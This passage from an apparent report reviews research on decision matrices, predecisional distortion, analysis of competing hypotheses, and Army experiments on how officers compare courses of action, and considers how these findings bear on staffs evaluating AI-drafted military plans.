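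This is to be expected of a good shortlist, because once a staff has discarded any plan that another beats on every criterion, each remaining plan is better than any given rival on some criteria and worse on others. Dawes's studies also predicted a measurable outcome for dozens or hundreds of people, so a few swapped places in the ranking hardly affected the correlation. A commander makes one choice, so a single swap at the top of the ranking changes which plan the commander orders.

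Equal weights worked in Dawes's best-known practical case. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, and civil liberties groups objected. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, asked the policymakers what a bullet should accomplish and asked ballistics experts to rate the bullets on those qualities. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the qualities equally. They found a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the existing one and was less likely to injure them, and the city council accepted it.

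Since the new bullet beat the old one on both criteria, no choice of weights could have reversed that ranking. Only eight of the bullets were undominated, so any sensible weights would have led to one of those eight. The experts who scored the bullets had no say in the weights, but a small headquarters may not be able to keep those roles separate.

Even with equal weights, the choice of criteria can favor one plan. If an officer who prefers plan A adds "tempo" to speed, protection and sustainment, and each plan scores the same on tempo as on speed, A's average rises to 62.5 while B and C both get 53.75. The four weights are equal, but speed is in effect counted twice and so has half of the total weight.

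## Laboratory experiments on criteria, weights and early favourites

A decision matrix guards against bias only if the people filling it in choose scores and weights without regard to which plan they already prefer. Psychologists have tested for decades whether people can do this, mostly with civilians choosing between brands, apartments, job offers or job applicants.

A matrix could help by making people look at every option, by having them set their standards before they know which option those standards favour, or by combining their judgments the same way each time. These effects are separate, so an experiment on one is weak evidence about the others.

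### How an early favourite changes the scores

Predecisional distortion means reading new information as favourable to the option that is currently ahead. In *The distortion of information during decisions*, Russo, Medvec and Meloy (1996) gave participants a reason to prefer one alternative at the start and found that they interpreted later information in its favour. Participants with no initial preference did the same once one alternative had moved ahead. Both effects were larger than the distortion that occurs after a decision, when people talk themselves into what they have chosen. *Predecisional distortion of product information* (1998), by the same researchers, reports two consumer experiments in which people read fairly balanced facts about two hypothetical brands, one attribute at a time. The distortion was about double the kind that occurs after a decision, and it appeared even when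 participants did not have to choose a brand.

In a typical experiment on early favourites, participants rate on a nine-point scale how far each new fact favours option A or option B, then name the option that is ahead. A control group rates the same facts, but each fact concerns a different pair of options, so no favourite can form. Suppose low ratings favour A and the control group's average for one fact is 5.7. A participant who leans towards A and rates that fact 4 has distorted it by 1.7 points.

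The average distortion is usually smaller. In *Limiting predecisional distortion by prior valuation of attribute components* (Carlson and Pearo, 2004), graduate students and university staff choosing between two real wines distorted the information by 0.43 points. In another experiment, professional salespeople choosing between two hypothetical restaurants distorted it by 1.37 points. The wine figure is only about 5 percent of the scale's range, but in the earlier example of plans scored on speed, protection and sustainment, five more points on a single criterion would have brought the AI-proposed plan level with the winner. This conversion is rough because the participants compared two options directly and did not score each one.

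*Predecisional Information Distortion* (DeKay, 2015) reviews experiments in which everyone eventually saw the same information, but the researchers varied which option the first facts favoured. This typically moved the share of people choosing an option by 20 to 30 percentage points. In one of these experiments, 431 Ohio State University students chose between pairs of risky options, such as two gambles or two medical treatments. When the first fact favoured an option, 65 percent chose it, compared with 38 percent when the first fact favoured its rival. Distortion fell by about 40 percent over four similar problems, but the first fact's effect on final choices did not shrink. This fall in distortion had little to do with whether participants thought they had been biased.

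DeKay cites experiments in which people distorted even exact numbers, and others in which paying people for accuracy did not remove the bias. People choosing between two apartments read features that both shared, such as a newly renovated interior, as favouring the apartment they already preferred. In some choices about risk, such as how to respond to a warning that a dam might fail, participants distorted the outcomes so much that one option seemed better whatever the probabilities were.

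That last result matters for sensitivity analysis. If a staff distorts its scores until the favoured plan leads on every criterion, that plan will win under any weights, so testing the weights will make the result look completely secure. Only checking the scores themselves could expose the distortion.

Adding options doesn't remove the distortion either. With four apartments, people overrated the leader and underrated the others. With six restaurants, they overrated the leader, rated the second-ranked restaurant about fairly, and underrated the rest, more so the lower they ranked. Participants had to rank all six after each new fact, which may have caused some of that pattern.

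A persuasive presentation can make an option the early favourite. Russo and Chaxel (2010), in *How persuasive messages can influence behavior without awareness*, compared people who saw television commercials before objective product information with people who saw them afterwards. A commercial shown first made its product the early leader, and people then interpreted the later facts in its favour. A fluent AI draft that reaches the staff before the wargame could have the same effect, as could a commander's remark. Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2007), in *Information distortion in the evaluation of a single option*, extended research on this bias to people judging one option with no rival. A good first impression could likewise help a draft pass screening.

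Some of this may be reasonable. If a drafting tool has produced sound plans all year, an officer should expect its next plan to be sound and may fairly interpret an ambiguous result as favourable. But the tool's good record should count only once. If the officer relies on it in every row of the matrix, it raises the scores for speed, protection and sustainment, which are then added together as if they were independent reasons to choose the plan.

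### Looking at every option

Filling in every cell should at least stop people from ignoring the alternatives, though neglect may not be the main problem. *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* reports three studies of what people looked up before making a choice. Prior preferences had no effect on which information they selected, and participants described trying to balance positive and negative facts. But they still evaluated what they found in favour of the option they preferred. A staff could likewise spend equal time on every plan and still score them unfairly.

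A matrix also keeps earlier scores in view while people enter new ones. In a Wake Forest University experiment with gambles, some students saw each new fact alone and others saw it below all the earlier facts. Average distortion was 0.30 points in the first group and 1.08 in the second. Seeing the earlier facts seems to have strengthened students' preference for the gamble that was ahead. But the early lead did not sway the second group's final choices any more than the first group's, possibly because the second group reconsidered the gambles once they could see all the facts together.

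A staff that adds up its scores may not take such a fresh look at the plans. The distorted scores go straight into the total, and an officer who reconsiders the plans as a whole at the end has to dispute the matrix's result. This is an inference, because the experiment did not use a matrix, but it is a reason to hide completed cells from the people still scoring.

The order in which people review information may matter as well. In *Leader-Driven Primacy*, Carlson, Meloy and Russo (2006) found that an early leader no longer affected final choices when people read everything about one option before reading about the other. Their design could not measure distortion in that condition. Army staffs similarly wargame each plan separately, but they then rank the plans one criterion at a time, as participants did in the experiments where distortion appeared.

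### Weights that move towards the choice

People also change their minds about which criteria matter. In *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction* (2004), Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak asked participants to rate job features such as salary, commuting time and office space, and to say how important each was. The participants then chose between two job offers, each better on some features, and rated the features again. Their ratings moved towards the offer they chose, which made a difficult trade-off look easier. DeKay notes that participants changed both how good they thought a feature was and how much weight they gave it.

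The researchers compared each person's earlier and later ratings. They could also influence these ratings by giving one job a more attractive location, which led people to think better of that job's other features even though those features had not changed. Simon and Read (2023), in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, explain many biases by such coherence-based reasoning, in which the evidence shapes the conclusion and the emerging conclusion changes how people judge the evidence.

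An officer can therefore shift a weight without calculating totals or intending to deceive anyone. The officer may sincerely believe that speed matters most, but have formed that belief while coming to prefer the fastest plan. Weights collected after the plans have been briefed may partly reflect a choice the officer has already made. Using a swing-weighting interview at that stage would improve the question, but the officer would still have the same favourite when answering it.

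These shifts don't seem to last. *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (Simon et al., 2008) found that the new preferences faded after the job decision. This suggests an easy check: a staff with enough time can ask the commander for the weights again some days later, without showing the table. If speed has dropped back to its earlier weight, the plan probably raised it. A staff planning overnight can't wait that long and would need to record the commander's weights before the drafts arrive.

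### Committing to standards first

The best-known experiments on committing to criteria in advance concern hiring. Uhlmann and Cohen (2005), in *Constructed Criteria*, asked participants to evaluate men and women for jobs associated with one sex, such as police chief. In the police example, an applicant was either streetwise or well educated. Participants changed the job requirements rather than misjudging the applicants' strengths, treating whichever qualities the man had as the ones a police chief needed. When participants committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's sex, the discrimination disappeared.

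The main effect has not held up. *Creative destruction in science* (Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, 2020), which Uhlmann co-wrote, reports a large preregistered repeat of the first of the 2005 experiments, with the analysis fixed beforehand. Male evaluators favoured women by 0.13 standard deviations, and female evaluators showed almost no preference. Of 194 researchers who forecast the results, 184 expected the male evaluators to discriminate against women. The applicant's sex had no overall effect on the hiring criteria.

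The result still gives the general idea some support, because participants who considered themselves especially objective did shift the criteria, though in favour of women. Social attitudes may have changed since 2005, and some participants may have guessed the purpose of the study. Tierney and colleagues did not repeat the experiment on committing to criteria. The evidence that commitment removes the bias is therefore still a single finding from a series with small samples, and a much larger study did not reproduce the bias itself.

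*Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs* (Ebersole, 2019), a doctoral dissertation, provides better evidence. Its final study presented parents and people who expected to have children with research on whether home care or day care is better for a child. Some participants stated which of two research methods they considered more valid, random assignment or statistical matching, before they learned what each study had found. Those who did not commit first tended to reject the method behind whichever result contradicted their beliefs. Committing first eliminated the link between participants' beliefs and their ratings of the evidence, and led them to change their beliefs more in response to the findings.

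Tierney and colleagues reanalysed these data and confirmed the effect. They also looked at participants who believed home care was better but used day care or planned to. In an earlier experiment, such people had judged research by what they hoped was true. In these data they judged it by what they believed, so there was no wishful thinking for a commitment to reduce. A staff that expects the AI-proposed plan to work resembles the people whom commitment helped, but one that needs the plan to work, perhaps because it has no time to draft another, may respond differently.

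Ebersole's other studies used word puzzles. People who predicted their scores before solving the puzzles were further off than people who gave their "prediction" afterwards, and they revised their view of their own verbal ability more. Military planners could likewise write down, before a wargame, how many casualties they expect and how long they expect the enemy to take to reach a given line. A poor result would then be harder to describe as roughly what everyone had expected.

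Carlson and Pearo tested a related remedy on scores. Before choosing, participants considered detailed descriptions of the attributes and their possible levels, without knowing which option had which level. According to DeKay's review, this eliminated the distortion. It seems to work because people form a firm opinion of each level before they have a favourite to support. Carlson and Bond (2006), in *Improving Preference Assessment*, used the same kind of exposure to limit the effect of context on stated preferences.

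A staff could do the same with the fixed scales described earlier by agreeing during mission analysis how many points each possible result is worth. That would be hard for a vague criterion such as "flexibility". In the hiring experiments, the applicants' qualities were clearly described, so the participants' bias showed up in the criteria. If a staff fixes its criteria but leaves the scores vague, the bias could move to the scores.

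Hiding an option's result or identity while people judge it is another way to keep their favourites from influencing the standards they apply. *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* (Celniker, 2022) applied this method to political disagreements about research. *A contest study to reduce attractiveness-based discrimination in social judgment* (2024) compared thirty interventions in hiring-style tasks with more than 20,000 people. The most effective ones mainly directed attention to the relevant criteria and away from the applicant's looks, but some very similar instructions had different effects. The wording of a reminder to use the criteria therefore needs to be tested before staffs can depend on it. Staffs would also find it hard to hide a plan's origin, because the officers who wrote the other plans would recognise their own work.

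In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked people to list their objectives for decisions that mattered to them, then showed them a longer list. In three studies, participants had left out nearly half of the objectives they later recognised as their own, and they considered the missing ones almost as important as those they had listed. A staff that sets its criteria early and refuses all later additions will therefore sometimes exclude something the commander cares about. The staff could start from a standard checklist and, if a new criterion still comes up, let somebody who has not seen the scores decide its weight.

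### Scoring separately and judging late

*A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, 2019) presents a procedure for business decisions, the mediating assessments protocol, that uses several of these ideas. Decision makers first list the judgments on which the decision depends. For a company considering an acquisition, these might include the target's technology and the fit between the two management teams. People then assess each item separately, on facts relevant to that item, and avoid forming an overall view until they have finished. The decision makers discuss the complete profile and only then use their intuition. The protocol resembles a weighted matrix, but a matrix does not itself keep one score from influencing the next, and the protocol does not require anyone to accept a total.

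The case for the protocol rests largely on hiring interviews. Kahneman recounts in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that, as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he replaced a general conversation with separate ratings of six traits. The sum of the ratings predicted soldiers' later performance much better than interviewers' overall impressions had under the old method. Interviewers also gave an intuitive rating after scoring the six traits, and it predicted performance as well as the sum did. So at least part of the benefit came from scoring the traits separately first, even if no one added up the scores.

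Later evidence points the same way. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, estimate a correlation of 0.42 between structured interviews and job performance, against 0.19 for unstructured ones. Structured interviews usually also ask every applicant the same questions, so separate scoring cannot explain the whole difference. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013) pooled studies that compared two ways of combining the same information about applicants, a formula and experts' overall judgment. Consistent with Dawes's results, the formula had the higher correlation with job performance, at 0.44 against 0.28 for the experts.

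But none of these studies shows that a formula corrects distorted scores. If officers overrate the AI-proposed plan on each criterion, its weighted total will be too high, however consistently they apply the formula.

Considering the opposite targets the scores more directly. In *Considering the Opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty research on whether it deters murder. People told to be fair and unbiased still rated studies by their conclusions, but the bias was smaller when people were asked whether they would have rated the same study the same way if it had found the reverse. A staff could ask this about any wargame result, such as whether the officers would have trusted the fuel estimate if it had favoured the other plan.

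The method also weakens anchoring among experts. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) asked German car mechanics and dealers to value a used car after hearing either a high or a low figure. The two groups' average estimates differed by about 1,000 marks. When the researchers first asked why the figure might be wrong, the difference fell to about a third of that. Cognitive forcing is meant to prevent anchoring from the start by making people form their own answer before they see software's advice.

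### The intelligence analyst's matrix

The closest test of filling in a table as a check on bias comes from intelligence work. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, devised the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The analyst lists hypotheses across the top of a table and evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis. Reading across each row shows whether that item helps distinguish between the hypotheses. The analyst then prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

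In an early trial, reported in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008) found that ACH reduced confirmation bias, but only among participants without professional experience of analysis, even though the method is intended for professionals.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) or to work without it. The task had correct probabilities, so the researchers could measure errors as well as study the analysts' written reasoning. Analysts trained in ACH did not follow all of its steps. The evidence that ACH reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgments less consistent and less accurate. Whitesmith (2019) tested the version of ACH taught to British intelligence staff and found that it did not significantly reduce confirmation bias or the effect of the order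 in which evidence arrived.

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) did not improve accuracy in two related experiments. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, found that analysts using ACH were better at judging which information was useful, but the control group's probability estimates were slightly more accurate. The researchers then adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up properly and averaged them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61 percent. Karvetski and Mandel (2020) gave 227 participants evidence from sources of varying reliability, and those using ACH again did no better than the others.

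These trials are evidence against the idea that a staff becomes fairer simply by considering every option against every item, as ACH requires. ACH does not ask analysts to commit beforehand to how they will read each piece of evidence, so an analyst with a favourite can mark an awkward item as "consistent". The large improvement in accuracy came from arithmetic that the researchers applied afterwards.

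A defender of decision matrices could reply that ACH is a poor table. Its consistency marks discard most of the information about how strongly an item of evidence supports a hypothesis, much as ranks discard the size of a difference between plans. Its scoring rule also concentrates on evidence against each hypothesis and neglects evidence for it. A matrix with measured results and agreed scales avoids both faults. The analysts were also trying to establish the facts of a situation, while a commander must decide what a plan's benefits are worth, a question with no objectively correct answer. The ACH trials therefore cannot settle whether weighted matrices work, but they put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that completing a table reduces bias.

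The evidence for setting standards before a favourite can influence them is more direct, but it comes from few experiments. It is stronger for agreeing in advance how to interpret evidence or value a result than for listing criteria. By far the most studies support combining information consistently, and these mainly concern repeated predictions.

### From consumers to staffs

None of the choice experiments above gave people a weighted matrix and let them change the weights after seeing the totals. A student choosing between two apartments has no commander whose preference is already known, did not draw up either option, and won't have to carry out the decision. The student is also given the facts about each apartment, whereas a military staff produces many of its own facts in the wargame, where an officer who favours one plan can affect the results before anyone enters a score.

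Some of these differences could help a staff. Officers have to explain their scores to colleagues, and an intelligence officer who plays the enemy well has a reason to look for weaknesses in every plan. Professional habits can also change the pattern of bias. In one study that DeKay reviews, doctors choosing between two diagnoses underrated the evidence for the trailing diagnosis but hardly overrated the evidence for the leading one, perhaps because they are trained to rule diagnoses out. Other studies of doctors found no advantage for the diagnosis that the early facts favoured, though DeKay suspects that how the questions were asked may explain this. The salespeople, who were also working professionals, distorted information more than the students and university staff who chose between wines.

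Most of these experiments also studied people deciding alone. On a staff, several officers can score the plans separately, and averaging their scores will cancel some of the distortion if each has a different favourite. But if they all read the same AI draft first, they may share a favourite, and averaging won't remove the distortion.

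## Experiments with officers comparing courses of action

Researchers have seldom watched officers fill in a decision matrix under controlled conditions. Much of the evidence comes from several experiments that the U.S. Army Research Institute, the Army's psychology laboratory, ran at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, around 1990. The plans were not AI-generated, and the most detailed experiment was small. But its officers had a mission, an enemy and a deadline, and most produced their own wargame results, as a real staff does.

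### Two plans and a river

*The Effects of Procedural Structure and Computer Support* (Fallesen, Carter and colleagues, 1992), usually cited as Technical Report 960, describes an experiment with 28 officers. All but one were majors or above, and they worked in teams of two. Each team played the planning staff of a division about to attack in Western Europe. The division commander's guidance gave them two courses of action, one with the main attack in the north and the other in the south. The team had to recommend one and justify the choice in writing.

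The southern plan ran into the larger concentration of enemy troops, so the northern plan looked easier at first. Its drawback, which took more work to find, was that the attackers would have to cross the River Fulda at night, at a stretch too deep to ford, with little bridging equipment and against a dug-in enemy. A panel of experts, including members of the Army's staff college, had worked on the problem for months beforehand and preferred the southern plan. Fallesen and colleagues acknowledge that other experts might have produced an equally good solution.

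Four teams could use any method they liked. Five followed nine steps on worksheets, from gathering facts and allotting forces to wargaming the critical events and comparing the two plans. Another five followed the same steps with software, including a spreadsheet that did the arithmetic.

To compare plans, the ten teams with set steps could choose from eight criteria measured in the wargame, such as equipment losses and the length of the battle, and five that relied on judgment, such as flexibility and risk. They scored each plan from 1 to 9 on every criterion they used, multiplied the scores by weights they chose, and added the results. They set the weights after the wargame, when they already knew how each plan had fared. The Army's current procedure calls for the commander to approve the weights before anyone drafts a plan.

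Eight of the ten teams with set steps chose the south, as did two of the four without them. Fallesen and colleagues paid more attention to the reasons teams gave. A team earned up to 4 points for noticing that the enemy's second line would be waiting in prepared positions at the river, and up to 3 for noticing the crossing and the shortage of bridges. Teams averaged 4.4 points with worksheets, 5.0 with software and about 1.3 without set steps. One team without set steps chose the south but scored nothing because it had noticed neither problem.

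The difference favours structured procedures and is statistically significant even in this small sample. But the teams did not have the same information. Before the wargame, the researchers gave the ten teams that followed set steps the experts' list of relevant facts, so that those teams would continue from a common baseline. The four free-working teams did not get the list, which appears to have included the enemy's second line in the north and the limited bridging, the points that the scoring rewarded. Observers also judged that only one of the four free-working teams knew enough about tactics and the task, compared with seven of the other ten. Better information and better-prepared officers may therefore explain some of the apparent benefit of structure.

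The spreadsheet prevented arithmetic mistakes but did not improve the justifications. Four of the five worksheet teams made at least one arithmetic mistake. One team added the durations of two simultaneous attacks. None of these mistakes changed a team's choice.

### How early the teams decided

Under the Army's training materials, officers were supposed to evaluate each plan separately and then compare the results before choosing one. Thirteen of the fourteen teams reached a conclusion before finishing those steps. The schedule reserved the last 15 percent of the working time for justifying the choice, but four teams had a favourite before half their time had passed.

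In five of the ten teams with set steps, at least one member later changed from an early conclusion, four times to the south and once to the north. The team with the best justification was among the earliest to decide and among those that changed. Fallesen and colleagues conclude that there was no primacy bias, meaning that first judgments had no undue influence.

The changes show that a favourite could lose under this procedure, as a genuine comparison requires. But ten teams are too few to rule out bias, and in half of them nobody changed their preference. The experts' list of facts, rather than the comparison, may also have prompted some of the changes by giving the teams new information.

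The order in which the commander's guidance named the plans had no visible effect on which plan teams chose. Two of the seven teams that read about the northern plan first chose it, as did two of the seven that read about it second. The guidance described both plans in the same short passage and in similar detail, so this is weak evidence about what happens when teams receive one plan complete and the other only in outline.

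Fallesen's (1993) review of two decades of research, *Overview of Army Tactical Planning Performance Research*, describes a less reassuring result. Military analysts had to predict the enemy's most likely route of attack and update the prediction as reports came in. They stayed confident in their first answer, gave more weight to evidence that supported it, and sometimes dismissed conflicting reports as enemy deception. Fallesen suggests that officers choosing their own plan behave differently because they expect several options to be workable. Even so, the review recommends that the Army stop advising officers to remain unbiased and avoid early decisions. Five teams in which somebody changed sides are weak evidence for that recommendation.

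### Whether the teams loaded their scores

On the criteria measured in the wargame, the two plans usually scored within 6 percent of each other. Three teams chose the south even though the north did better on the measured criteria overall. The gaps on the judged criteria were much larger, often more than 18 percent, and all ten teams chose the plan that did better on them. Fallesen and colleagues write in their summary that the teams "seemed to load the subjective factors" so that the outcome would match their choice.

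Teams that scored honestly could still have chosen the plan that led on the judged criteria in all ten cases. Suppose the northern plan gets 300 points on the measured criteria and 250 on the judged criteria, while the southern plan gets 290 and 320. The southern plan wins by 610 to 550 because its 70-point lead on the judged criteria outweighs its 10-point deficit on the measured ones. A team that simply follows the total will therefore choose the plan that leads on the judged criteria. The match between choices and judged scores is suspicious only if the teams chose a plan before they entered the scores.

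There is some evidence that they had. At least one member of each of these ten teams had reached a conclusion before the comparison began. Two teams also gave the south a larger lead than the experts did, one about twice as large and the other about three times. But the experts' own judged scores favoured the south, so most teams leaned in the direction the experts thought right.

The weights are no clearer. These are the average weights among the teams that used each criterion, next to the experts' weights:

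| Criterion | Teams' average weight | Experts' weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mission accomplishment (judged) | 95 | 100 |
| Battle duration (measured) | 90 | 80 |
| Friendly equipment losses (measured) | 74 | 100 |
| Effective use of assets (judged) | 73 | 60 |
| Help to future operations (judged) | 71 | 40 |
| Enemy equipment losses (measured) | 68 | 60 |
| Flexibility (judged) | 60 | 80 |
| Risk (judged) | 53 | 80 |

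The averages combine eight teams that chose the south with two that chose the north, so they don't show whether any one team picked weights to suit its plan. If the southern teams had done so, risk was an obvious criterion to inflate, because the river crossing was the main danger in the northern plan. But on average, the teams gave risk much less weight than the experts did.

Fallesen and colleagues do not describe any team changing a weight or score after seeing a total. Later in the report, they offer a more charitable explanation, which is that criteria such as risk let officers record a conclusion about the crossing that depended on several conditions at once and did not fit any of the measured criteria.

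The remark about loading is therefore a reasonable suspicion that fits the order of events, not an observation of weight tuning. Predecisional distortion could have produced the same totals without anyone intending it. A stronger test would have collected the weights before the wargame and had the judged criteria scored by officers who didn't know which course of action the team favoured.

### Why the measured criteria decided so little

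The officers found it very hard to forecast a battle. On average, the worksheet teams expected the division to lose 130 major items of equipment under the northern plan, while the experts expected 341. The teams expected the battle to last 35 hours under the northern plan and 37 under the southern, while the experts expected 47 and 33. If the experts were right, the teams misjudged both which plan would finish sooner and by how much.

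The officers knew their forecasts were poor, and rated their confidence in them at an average of 2 on a five-point scale, or "not very confident". They reported that neither doctrine nor their instruction gave adequate guidance on making such projections, and useful data on losses were scarce. According to Fallesen and colleagues, many teams were "making unsophisticated guesses to satisfy the spreadsheet with a number".

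Better forecasts would not have solved the whole problem, because the experts' totals for the two plans were also close. After converting their results to the nine-point scale, the experts scored the plans equally on friendly losses and on enemy losses, and two points apart on the length of the battle. The crossing was dangerous because a deep river, darkness, few bridges and a prepared enemy were combined, and a weighted sum cannot represent such a combination because it adds each effect separately. The teams also added the results of the crossing to those of every other event in the battle, which hid how much depended on the crossing.

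Fallesen and colleagues found that it was more useful for a team to look for information that one plan would be infeasible or more likely to fail. This suggests that a staff checking an AI-proposed plan should ask which single event could ruin it before looking at the total score. The set steps still seem to have helped with that search, because they made officers work through the critical events in sequence, including the river crossing. Teams that worked freely mostly judged the plans from the starting positions on the map.

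### An earlier aid with better weights

By 1978 the Army already had a better way to ask for weights, called swing weighting. *A Prototype Aid for Evaluating Alternative Courses of Action for Tactical Engagement* (Kibler, Watson and colleagues, 1978) describes a program for the IBM 5100, an early portable computer, that asked an officer to score each plan on 24 criteria and then set the weights by this method. The officers found swing weighting difficult, and many tended to slip back into rating how important a criterion was in general, as Parnell and Trainor's students did decades later.

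The program also calculated the smallest combined change in the weights that would make a different plan win. In one sample printout, the weight on criteria concerning the officer's own forces would have had to fall from about 50 percent of the total to about 3 percent. An officer could then be confident that small errors in the weights would not change the winner. Kibler and colleagues also meant the calculation to warn officers when they could.

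In a trial at Fort Leavenworth, eight officers ranked three plans before and after using the aid, and only one of them changed the ranking. Together they named 31 criteria before using it and 49 after. The increase came from criteria on the program's own list, which made up 16 of the first 31 and 41 of the later 49. Either the officers' first rankings were sound, or they scored the plans in line with those rankings. The trial couldn't show which, because the only standard was the staff college's preferred solution, and three of the four officers in the less familiar of the two exercises disagreed with it.

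Kibler and colleagues explicitly assumed that all the alternatives were "serious contenders", an assumption many later users of matrices make without stating it. They wrote that a staff would hardly need a decision aid if it already had a favourite and had added the other plans only as a formality. Staffs do not always compare serious contenders. According to Fallesen's review, the three plans a staff produces are sometimes called the "best", the "look-alike" and the "throw-away".

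Sensitivity analysis does not protect against throwaway options. A favoured option compared with two of them wins by a wide margin, and only a very large change in the weights would reverse the result. The result therefore looks more robust than it would if the alternatives had been serious.

Decision aids can also affect groups and individuals differently. In *Decision Making Under Uncertainty and Time Stress*, Leddo, O'Connor and colleagues (1996) gave some participants aids for interpreting intelligence and wargaming a tactical problem. The aids affected the quality of individuals' decisions by helping them assess the situation more accurately. They also changed which plans groups recommended, but not by improving the groups' understanding of the situation. Aided groups tended to recommend risky plans that were unlikely to succeed. The aids were neither weighted matrices nor AI systems,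 so the study suggests only that a tool tested on individual officers may work differently in a staff.

### The case for improving one plan

Some researchers went further and argued that experienced officers should not normally compare several plans. The psychologist Gary Klein studied fire commanders and nurses monitoring very premature babies, who have to act while the situation gets worse. He concluded that they rarely compare options. They recognise the situation as a familiar type, recall an action that suits it, and imagine carrying it out. They go ahead if it seems good enough, modify it if they see a problem, and turn to another action only if that fails. Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making.

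Military planners often behave similarly. Fallesen's review covers a study of battalion planners in which 26 of 27 decisions fitted Klein's description. In another study, two colonels at the Army War College developed at most two plans, the second a revision of the first, although they knew this went against their instructions. An analysis of decisions in the 1973 Yom Kippur War found that commanders had usually adopted the first option anyone raised.

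These observations don't show that the planners chose well. A staff that takes the first idea may be using its experience, or it may be skipping a step it finds tedious. The argument for a single plan needs evidence that comparing alternatives doesn't improve the result, or that the time is better spent on something else.

Lussier (1992), in *Early Decisions and Concurrent Option Comparison in Problem Solving Groups*, looked for that evidence among Army captains on a staff course. In the exercise, groups of eleven had a fixed budget for new training devices and had to decide which devices to buy, where to put them, whom to hire, how to share out the training and how much to set aside for maintenance. A formula scored the finished solution, and a score of 88 or below generally meant that the plan achieved no training.

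The first experiment had usable results from 73 groups. Lussier randomly assigned them to four levels of pressure to compare several solutions side by side. In the groups under no pressure, one captain was called the process monitor but had no instructions. In the others, the monitor had orders to enforce the comparison and received more advice at each level, including descriptions of several workable solutions at the highest.

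| Pressure to compare | Groups | Groups that considered several solutions at once | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 1 | 345 |
| Low | 16 | 8 | 296 |
| Medium | 19 | 7 | 320 |
| High | 19 | 12 | 275 |

The pressure made comparison more common but did not raise the scores. The differences between the averages are small enough that they could be due to chance. Among the groups under pressure, those that compared averaged 324 points and those that did not averaged 263. Lussier attributes this gap to ability rather than to any benefit from comparing, because the more capable groups were better at both following the instructions and doing the task. The groups under no pressure are evidence for this, because they averaged 345 points with almost no comparison.

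About half the groups under pressure never proposed several solutions, so the experiment is not a clean test of comparison done properly. Lussier accepts this but replies that a method is hard to recommend for this type of problem if well-trained, motivated captains cannot carry it out in five hours.

### Deciding early

In the second experiment, 33 more groups had 90 minutes to outline three solutions, choose one and present their reasons. They then spent two hours working out the details of their choice and about half an hour looking for errors. They averaged 434 points, compared with 309 for all the groups in the first experiment. Complete failures fell from 16.4 percent to none. The improvement over the groups under no pressure, which averaged 345 points, was also statistically significant.

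In the first experiment, the groups that considered several solutions took an average of two hours and 37 minutes to identify them and did not choose one until after four hours. That left them less than an hour to work out the details. The other groups chose early, so they had much more time to make one solution work.

Every group that decided early still had to outline three options and explain its choice, so Lussier tested a short comparison followed by long development, and the result is not evidence against comparing plans. The new procedure also included a timetable, an interim presentation and a separate check for errors, any of which could have helped. In this exercise, mistakes by one part of a group could ruin the whole solution, so the error check alone may explain much of the reduction in failures.

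Lussier did not assign groups at random between the two experiments either, so the 33 groups could have differed from the earlier 73 in ways that affected their scores. Both experiments used captains from the same course, at the same stage and in their usual classes, which makes a large difference less likely. But scores in this exercise varied with who worked together. In earlier trials on the thirtieth day of the course, groups of strangers averaged 410 points and groups of classmates 285, a gap of 125 points, which is the same as the gap between Lussier's two experiments.

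The budgeting task, which involved allocating training devices, also had no enemy who could make a good plan obsolete while the group worked on the details. The captains had no special knowledge of the subject, so the exercise could not test Klein's claim that experts recognise a good option early.

Peter Thunholm, a Swedish officer and researcher, later turned Klein's idea into a planning method in which the staff develops one course of action in depth. In tests with Swedish officers, the method produced plans of roughly the same quality as conventional planning with several options. This supports the view that drafting extra plans is often wasted effort. But average quality can stay the same even if a few staffs keep a poor plan, so the tests don't show that a staff working on one plan will notice when its first idea is bad.

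### Whether AI makes plans ready-made

Lussier accepts comparison for some problems. Captains on the same course used a matrix without difficulty when they had to recommend one of six armoured vehicles. The exercise supplied the vehicles and their specifications, so the captains only had to evaluate them. In the budgeting exercise, as in most military planning, producing even one workable solution took great effort.

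Lussier expects comparison to be worthwhile when options are easy to specify, the differences between them are clear, and choosing the best one largely determines success. Deciding early suits problems with several acceptable solutions, where details can go badly wrong and time is short. It also suits experts, who can judge whether a plan is good enough without comparing it with another.

None of these experiments involved an AI draft, so applying them to AI-proposed plans requires inference. Fast drafting seems to make planning more like the vehicle exercise. If software can produce three complete plans in a few minutes, the staff no longer has to spend hours developing alternatives. The complaint that extra plans waste effort is then much weaker, at least for drafting.

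Scoring plans remains difficult even when officers do not have to devise them. In the river experiment, the commander's guidance supplied both plans in outline, but the officers still could not distinguish between them on the measured criteria because they could not predict the results of either. A plan's casualties have to be forecast, unlike a vehicle's top speed, which a buyer can look up. A tool that drafts plans quickly may not forecast their results any better than the officers did.

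The case for improving a single plan is also weaker when the plan comes from software. In Klein's account, the first option is usually good because it comes from the decision maker's own experience. An officer who improves an AI draft follows similar steps but starts from a plan that did not come from that experience. The remaining safeguard is the officer's ability to imagine how the plan would unfold, and the officers in the river experiment had little confidence in that ability. An experienced planner could bring back some of the benefit of experience by sketching a plan before reading the AI draft.

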